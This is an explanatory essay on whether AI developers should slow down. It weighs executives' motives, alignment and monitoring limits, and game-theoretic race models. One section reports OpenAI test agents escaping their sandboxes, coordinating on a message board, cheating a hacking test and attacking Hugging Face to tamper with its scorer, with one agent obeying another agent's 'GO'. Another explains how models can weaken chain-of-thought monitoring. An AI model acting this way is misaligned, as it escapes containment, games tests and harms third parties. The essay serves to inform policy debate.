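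Still, Altman might well have made the same decision without being worried about safety. If he had an 80% chance of postponing for financial reasons alone, and a 90% chance if he was also worried about safety, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that he was worried should now think it about 53% likely.

Anthropic, meanwhile, went ahead with its own listing. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He does not think Altman or Musk believes his own statements. Yet one of the two executives he distrusts had postponed a listing, while Amodei, whom he trusts most, had not. This makes it hard to judge executives' fear by their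 companies' plans for the stock market. A chief executive who thinks his company is the safest one building AI has a reason to raise as much money for it as he can.

### Is fear good advertising?

The charge of hype is older than the current warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. Critics accused it of seeking publicity, and OpenAI published the full model that November. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, objected that it exaggerated what the systems could do. They thought talk of imagined future minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. This objection is partly about the effects of warnings, which can make a product look more powerful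 than it is even if the people giving them are sincere.

Advertising doesn't easily explain fears that developers voiced before they had a product. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, when his company had nothing to sell. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both men may have been trying to attract money and talented recruits, which founders need, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who shared these fears. But it would be odd to invent a fear years before having a product and then keep up the pretence for over a decade.

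If the stated fears were advertising, we would also expect people to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their words for the press. This is one man's account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 offers some support, because he left so that he could speak freely about the risks, which suggests that working there had made him say less.

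The public does not seem won over by the industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area, more than oppose nuclear plants. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Much of this anger is about electricity bills rather than extinction, but an industry facing such opposition gains little by telling voters that its product might kill them. Altman is evidently aware of the mood. He told TIME in August that "people are pretty negative on AI", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

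Investors and corporate customers may react differently from voters, so the advertising explanation remains possible. It best explains claims about how powerful a model is, but it poorly explains admissions that the maker cannot control the model, because a bank choosing software for its accounts wants something both powerful and controllable.

### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture is a more serious alternative explanation for the stated fears, because the companies are asking for rules. Sacks has made this accusation repeatedly. In July he attacked efforts to label Chinese open-source models as products of intellectual property theft. American start-ups build on these models. The coding company Cursor, for example, took China's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on its own data. Sacks argued that the label would scare other developers away, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have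 the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)).

In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) makes a financial version of the argument. She writes that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". Karpf makes a similar argument, though his politics are very different. He says Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a government mandate for the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

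Both regulatory capture and sincere belief would produce this pattern. A company that thought certain tests were necessary would adopt them first and then ask the government to require them of everyone. Seeing how a company treats a rule that is good for safety but bad for its own business would help distinguish the two.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do "the very opposite". His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or block bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue", said Dean Ball, its head of strategic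 futures. Ball's admission is candid, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed the audit bills.

The lobbying counts against sincerity, but less than it first appears to, because a company could want audits and still object to a badly drafted bill or to a different law in every state. That defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had also campaigned for an audit law it could accept. Altman did promise in September to let in outside evaluators, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. It's also possible that the research staff and the lobbyists want different things.

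The same lobbying is a problem for the capture theory. An audit costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs OpenAI, so a company trying to shut out small rivals should have welcomed the bills. OpenAI's opposition looks more like an ordinary dislike of being regulated. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* mentions the possibility that executives talk about slowing down to head off stricter regulation, or because they have overextended themselves financially. Either motive would explain why they speak favorably about pacing but resist binding audits.

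Musk's sincerity is the hardest to defend. He incorporated the company that became xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. The company had no model, so it would have lost nothing from a halt and gained six months to catch up. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, so he may have believed in the danger and also trusted himself more than he trusted OpenAI. But his actions that month required no sacrifice, and someone who only wanted to slow a rival would have done the same.

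Sacks's test of sincerity is whether the developers will hold back on their own. After Amodei's essay and Altman's endorsement, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the leading developers, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks does not share their fears, and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

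It is fair to challenge anyone who says that slowing down is urgent and then waits for a law. A company that wanted rules only to hurt its rivals would not slow down before it had them. Anthropic has since put off a training run and OpenAI has halted one, both without an antitrust waiver or an approval regime. These steps are small, but they are more than the capture theory predicts. Failing to stop altogether would not prove that the fears are fake, because someone who is certain that a rival will build the same system anyway may be terrified of it and still see no point in stopping alone.

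### Cal Newport's reply to Hubinger

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, accepts that Anthropic's researchers mean what they say, and thinks their sincerity makes matters worse. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes researchers who believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction, who probably can't avoid deploying it by accident, and who have declared "no interest in stopping".

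Newport argues that the danger comes from a narrow type of system. He describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He thinks Hubinger must mean agents that have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on their actions, and permission to run for days without supervision. Newport says the companies could stop work on these tomorrow with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue, so he guesses that they continue for ideological reasons. He uses the writer Adam Becker's phrase "technological salvation" for the belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and he suspects that many people in these companies see themselves as its prophets.

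Newport is right that the companies choose which systems to build, and that talk of "AI" as a single unstoppable thing hides this. His other claims are weaker. Hubinger was writing about superintelligence and the next ten years, not only about the agents that caused trouble in the summer. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, so he has replaced Hubinger's forecast with one he finds more plausible. His revenue claim is also doubtful, because an agent that can keep going for days is useful for large programming jobs and automated research, and companies that gave it up would probably fall behind in both. The researchers also didn't say they had no interest in stopping. Marks had partly blamed commercial pressure, which is the opposite of what Newport calls "acting outside market interest".

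### Believing it and profiting from it

People can be both sincere and self-interested, though most of these arguments treat the two as alternatives. One way this happens is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which a person believes they are weighing evidence honestly but demands less of it for conclusions that suit them. The belief that AI is dangerous does not suit an AI company, but the belief that somebody worse will build it first does, because it turns the danger into a reason to carry on. Coxon described something like this to Axios, saying that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, self-interest has affected these people's views of their rivals more than their views of the risk.

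Self-selection also affects which views are common among employees. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to prefer Anthropic over a company that talks less about safety. Someone who thinks nobody should build it will probably not apply, or will leave, as Coxon did. The people who remain tend to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that they should be building it. Social circles may strengthen the effect. Several leaders, particularly at Anthropic, belong to the "rationalist" community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that has long discussed human extinction. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo suspects this subculture plays some role in the warnings, though he isn't sure how much. So even when hundreds of employees agree, their opinions are not independent.

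None of this settles whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from a fear that is well founded. Likewise, Nvidia sells chips to anyone in the race, but Huang's confidence in the market could still be correct. Motives matter less when people can examine the evidence themselves, as they can with the attack on Hugging Face, than when they have to take someone's word.

The best complaint about Coxon concerns his lack of specifics rather than his motives. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that he was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he revealed nothing that was not already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agrees that he should have been more specific, though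 she thinks his vagueness may make it easier for other researchers to speak. His enormous audience doesn't make up for the missing evidence. Lichtenberg points to work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether it is true or false.

Motives matter more in choosing a remedy. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience but still doesn't want him to design the rules, because he expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic. A sincere executive can mistake what is good for his company for what is good for everyone, and he will argue for the company's interests more persuasively than a cynic would.

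## What is the case for holding AI capability back until it is better understood?

Whether pacing is a good idea does not depend on the motives of the people proposing it. Two of the fullest arguments for it came out within a week of each other in September 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, described the weaknesses of current methods for aligning and monitoring AI, and Amodei explained what developers could do with more time. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

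1. Developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.
2. They therefore have to watch what models do, and their best method of watching is getting weaker.
3. The more capable a misaligned model is, the more damage it can do.
4. Capability is growing faster than it used to, because AI now does much of the research, so developers have less time to find and fix the problems in each model.
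5. Capability should therefore grow no faster than the evidence that people can control it.

The conclusion also assumes that developers would use the extra time well, and that the benefit would outweigh what people lose by waiting. Most objections to pacing dispute one of these assumptions.

Amodei published a forerunner of this argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, instead of judging it only by its output. Amodei thought they were in a race with the models' growing intelligence. He hoped that by 2027 they could detect most of a model's problems by examining its insides, much as a doctor reads a brain scan. At that time he only wanted safety research to go faster, because he thought nobody could stop the technology's progress. By September 2026 he had decided that capability development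 also had to slow down.

### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Modern AI is "grown more than designed", as Pachocki puts it. Nobody can fully describe how the resulting system behaves as a whole. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people running them. Current methods also improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, which presumably include good judgement.

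Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has given it. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or its situation is unfamiliar. If a company asks an agent to cut its data storage bill, an agent with goal alignment alone might delete the only backups, since nobody told it to keep them. One with value alignment would realise that the company wants its backups, or would at least ask. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, because anyone who really cares about a goal has to work out the intention behind it. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

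The difficulty is generalization, which means applying what a model learned in training to new situations. As models become more capable, people give them work that looks less and less like their training, and the models increasingly interact with other AI systems that are also changing. Pachocki also wants a model to keep its values whether or not it believes that people are supervising it. This is hard to test, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

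Developers mainly use two kinds of alignment training, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each:

- **Rewarding good behaviour.** While a model learns to complete tasks, another AI usually grades its actions against a set of written principles. This works well in the average case but can fail in situations that the training did not cover.
- **Building on pretraining.** Developers give the model text that encourages good behaviour, or steer it towards the well-behaved characters it has already read about. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal.

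Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worries that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. The case for pacing therefore depends on how fast each improves relative to the other. Someone could agree with him about the weaknesses of current methods and still reject pacing if they expected alignment research to catch up without a slowdown.

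### Reading a model's reasoning

Without a good theory of generalization, developers have to check what their training produced. Pachocki considers the ability to check arguably more important currently than the alignment techniques. OpenAI's main approach has been to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

The method depends on a rule OpenAI sets for itself: it rewards the model for the outcome of its reasoning and tries never to grade the reasoning. If the model lost points for writing "I will cheat", it might learn to cheat without writing it down, but it has no direct incentive to hide anything in reasoning that nobody grades. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

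Pachocki says that OpenAI's evaluations show its ability to rely on this method "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
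- Better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning at all.

The last of these is especially awkward for anyone who wants to keep scaling, because it comes from the same progress that makes the models useful. Pachocki is hopeful about fixes, such as combining the written reasoning with monitors that directly access the network's internal activity, but he still expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress generally. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean that companies will choose to slow down or governments will make them. Companies could also lose confidence in their monitoring and carry on anyway.

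### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The main one was a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes with no internet access and no approved way to talk to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still managed to reach the internet and communicate with each other.

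Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents set up a shared message board and worked together on ways to cheat.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents without taking payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner,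 2026).

They most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had the right answers, but had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check whether they had found those answers legitimately. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Amodei was referring to this when he called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", though OpenAI also found that some agents obstructed each other's work and a few refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another recognised that the attack was outside its task and stopped, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

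Pachocki uses the incident as an example of values that only partly carried over. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into another company's computers, which went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Training may also have made the behavior worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the main model's training runs and found that complex cheating had become more frequent and that the run had then reinforced it.

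OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". A sceptic could reasonably call it carelessness, since OpenAI had left many of its protections off during the test. It later found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed the agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant.

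So the attack is better evidence that OpenAI failed to use its safeguards than that no safeguard would have worked. It still supports pacing in two ways. Overlooking warnings and leaving tests unprotected are mistakes people make when they move fast. And the monitor that would have raised the alarm works by reading the models' written reasoning, a method that Pachocki says is becoming less reliable.

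The agents were not rebelling against people, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Amodei fears a swarm that is more capable and just as misaligned. A more capable swarm need not be more dangerous if developers make each generation much better aligned than the last, and pacing is meant to give them time to do that.

### How much has AI research sped up?

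Amodei's other reason for pacing is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. METR tested this claim at his company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

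METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny gives these figures for the speed-up:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
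| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the result, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

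Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that there was a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

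Doubling the rate of capability growth requires a much larger increase in research effort, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

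Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

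Other measures of AI's contribution are less useful than they look. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI says that by mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort, although Kahn describes it as three days of research output. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

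METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, although they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The acceleration in AI progress still matters for pacing because safety checks take time. If progress has doubled in speed, capability now grows as much during a three-month check as it used to during a six-month one.

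### When models arrive faster than anyone can check them

An invented example shows what happens when checks take longer than development. Suppose that a company needs two months to build each new model with help from the last one. A single team needs three months to check each model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and it can check only one at a time. Each generation then waits a month longer than the one before it:

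| Model | Ready | Check begins | Time in the queue | Ready if the company waits 60 days between models | Time in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 0 | None | Month 0 | None |
| Second | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 month | Month 4 | None |
| Third | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months | Month 8 | None |
| Fourth | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months | Month 12 | None |

Now suppose the company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A model then arrives every four or five months, and the queue disappears. But only the 90-day wait lets the team finish checking a model before the company uses it for research. With a 60-day wait, the company spends a month building the next model with one that the team hasn't finished checking.

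Hiring a second team instead would also remove the queue, but each check would still take three months, and the company would have built the next model before the check ended. More capable models may also take longer to check. If a check took six months, the queue would return even with a fixed 90-day wait. This is a reason to make the limit depend on the results of the checks as well as on the calendar.

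### Do defence and alignment research need stronger AI?

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a narrow window in which people can use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

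Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. But it isn't entirely circular if the danger comes from somebody else. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A cautious developer that stopped now might leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers.

But the defence argument is mainly a reason to give defenders today's best models before attackers have anything similar. It is a weaker reason to train the next model as fast as possible, since criminals could steal that model or it could itself escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI was running partly to decide what safeguards its models needed. If all the leading developers slowed down, attackers' tools would also improve more slowly, so the defence argument is strongest against a company slowing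 down alone.

Alignment research may also need stronger models. Pachocki points out that progress in safety has usually come with progress in capability. Training models on human feedback was central to the first AI assistants, and monitoring the chain of thought became possible only with reasoning models. OpenAI now wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it for alignment research.

This is a good objection to a long pause, because researchers would run out of new systems to learn from. It is much weaker against pacing, under which developers keep training models and have longer to study each one. The plan for an automated researcher also has a problem, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, and capability is usually easier to measure. People would also have to judge alignment work by a system whose own alignment was still in question.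 Pachocki's answer is to both use AI for alignment research and coordinate a slowdown.

### What delay costs

Delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths if it would cure diseases. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the risks of superintelligence to wide attention, tries to weigh the lives it might save against the danger of building it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing the operation is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, although even a superintelligence could not prevent every death.

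His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases remaining life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when the risk is below about 97%. If the medicine raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

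Few people who want to slow AI development want to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant. In these models, waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

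The same assumptions make it possible to test Amodei's claim that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk of launching now is 10%, a one-year delay increases life expectancy if it brings the risk below about 7.8%, and a two-year delay does so if it brings the risk below about 5.5%. If two years of alignment work would halve the risk to 5%, the delay is just worth it, even counting every death in the meantime.

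Much longer delays are harder to justify this way. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to put off superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, that is a 12-year delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, even a delay that removed the risk completely would increase life expectancy only if the risk in 2028 were above about 25%.

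These results count only the interests of people alive now. Among them, those who are old or seriously ill gain more from an early launch than those who are young and healthy. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that much longer delays can be best if future generations also count, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the paper leaves out important factors and that readers should not dwell on its exact numbers.

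Bostrom and Amodei disagree most about when to slow down. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, often for months or a few years. Amodei thinks current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If Amodei is right, much of the benefit that Bostrom expects from a later pause is available now.

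The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to prefer Amodei's timing. A pause before deployment helps only if the system stays contained while people study it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, long before anyone considered releasing the main model, and a superintelligence would be much better at escaping.

### Wasted time and stored-up computing power

Developers might also waste a pause. Bostrom lists several ways one could go wrong, including "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms and slow down useful products without reducing the real danger. Amodei accepts that pacing must not become "an empty exercise".

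OpenAI's response to the attack suggests what useful work would look like. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it isolated its test environments better and extended its monitoring. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI has completed these specific tasks, but completing them would not show that a superintelligence is aligned.

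A slowdown that depended on test results would be harder to waste than one of fixed length, because a company that learned nothing could not proceed. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch early if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines are crude. A system fails each one with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. A single pass does little to distinguish these two, but it is stronger evidence against an 80% risk, since a system that dangerous would pass only 20% of the time. Tests like these would therefore catch the worst systems but could not show that a system was safe.

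Computing power could accumulate during a slowdown as well. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back, the first models after the limit ends could be far more capable than the last ones before it. For example, if the computing power available for training doubled every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could be four times as large as the last, and people would have had no chance to adapt to anything in between. AI systems that do research could make the jump even larger, because the extra chips could run more of them.

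This is a serious problem for a pause that ends on a fixed date. Pacing reduces the problem, since the limit rises in steps and people see the intermediate models, but the unused computing power would remain, and a company that broke the rules could use it to make a sudden jump. Companies might buy fewer chips if they expected the limit to last, though they would still need plenty to serve their customers.

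### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei rejects the pause that Musk and others called for in March 2023 because he thinks that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, slowing down became worthwhile only when models were capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways.

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause asked companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit them. It also asked developers to help governments set up capable regulators and make companies liable for harm. None of this work required a model that could deceive people. More than three years later, Pachocki is still asking for "shared safety bars" that outside auditors or government agencies could enforce, so the work was needed and has taken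 a long time.

An early pause might still have done harm. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to accept another when they need it. A six-month halt in 2023 would have ended long before any model did something like the attack on Hugging Face. It could also have delayed the reasoning models that made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. Pachocki says the first results that gave him confidence in those models came in mid-2023.

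However, he recalls spending the night after those results wondering how to alert people to what was coming, so at least some people at the frontier already had a reason to want more preparation. Amodei now argues that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. That benefit doesn't depend on how capable the models are, so a pause in 2023 could have provided it too.

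## Why might no company slow down alone?

A slowdown could benefit AI companies as a group and still be a bad choice for any one of them acting alone. Coxon wrote in the posts announcing his resignation that people often respond to warnings like his by asking, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why developers might keep building even if their fears are sincere. Whether a frightened company should slow down depends on what its rivals will do, and on how much its own restraint would reduce the danger.

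### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. Each earns 5 if both race or both slow down. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. A disaster would cost each company *L*. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both slow down, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. These numbers are invented.

A company's expected payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of a disaster times *L*:

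| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 5 − 0.02*L* | 2 − 0.12*L* |
| **Company races** | 8 − 0.12*L* | 5 − 0.20*L* |

If the rival slows down, racing earns the company an extra 3 but adds ten percentage points to the risk. Slowing down is therefore better when 0.10*L* > 3, or when *L* is above 30. If the rival races, racing again earns an extra 3 but adds only eight points, so *L* has to be above 37.5 before slowing down is better. The company's best choice changes as *L* passes these thresholds:

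| *L* | Both slow down | Company races alone | Company slows down alone | Both race | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 35 | 4.3 | 3.8 | −2.2 | −2.0 | Do the same as the rival |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

When *L* is below 30, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer that both slow down. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because when *L* is 20, a company that is certain its rival will slow down still gets 5.6 by racing and only 4.6 by slowing down too.

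When *L* is between 30 and 37.5, the companies are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Both companies slowing down is now a Nash equilibrium, which means neither could gain by changing its choice alone. Both racing is also a Nash equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When *L* is 35, a company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its rival will. When *L* is 31, it needs to be about 84% sure.

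Above 37.5 there is no dilemma, and both companies slow down without any agreement.

If 10 is everything the market will ever be worth, a disaster that bankrupted a company would cost it at most 8. A company that cared only about profit would then always be in the prisoner's dilemma. For *L* to reach 30, the people in charge must also care about losses that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as their own deaths or everyone else's. This is one reason it matters whether executives mean what they say about the dangers of AI.

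The two companies might also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. If *L* is 50 for one and 20 for the other, the more worried company slows down and its rival races. The company that slows down gets −4.0 and its rival gets 5.6, while the risk of disaster remains at 12%.

### How much does one company's restraint achieve?

If a single reckless developer were enough to cause the disaster, it would be realistic to set the risk at 20% even when only one company races. With the other numbers unchanged, a company that slows down against a racing rival now gets 2 − 0.20*L*, and one that races gets 5 − 0.20*L*. Racing is better by 3, whatever the value of *L*. If *L* were 1,000, the company would get −198 by slowing down and −195 by racing.

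So a company is never better off slowing down alone while its rival races, however terrible the disaster would be. It would race whether it was terrified of the disaster or indifferent to it.

The same change makes it easier for the companies to hold back together. If the rival slows down, racing now adds 18 points to the risk instead of ten, so a company should slow down too whenever *L* is above about 16.7. The prisoner's dilemma now covers a smaller range, and everything above it is an assurance game, in which a frightened company would slow down if its rival did but never alone.

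In this example, a company that slows down while its rival races loses 3. If slowing down lowers the chance of a disaster by *d*, it is worthwhile only when *d* × *L* > 3, where *L* is the company's loss from a disaster. *L* has to be above 37.5 if *d* is eight percentage points, and above 300 if *d* is one point. Whether fear leads a company to slow down therefore depends on how much its slowing down would lower the total risk.

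An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, the first developer to build superintelligence gains *W* if the system is aligned, and its rival loses the same amount. If the system is misaligned, both lose *D*. When the probability of misalignment is above *W* / (*W* + *D*), a developer does best to pause if its rival pauses. This threshold is 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

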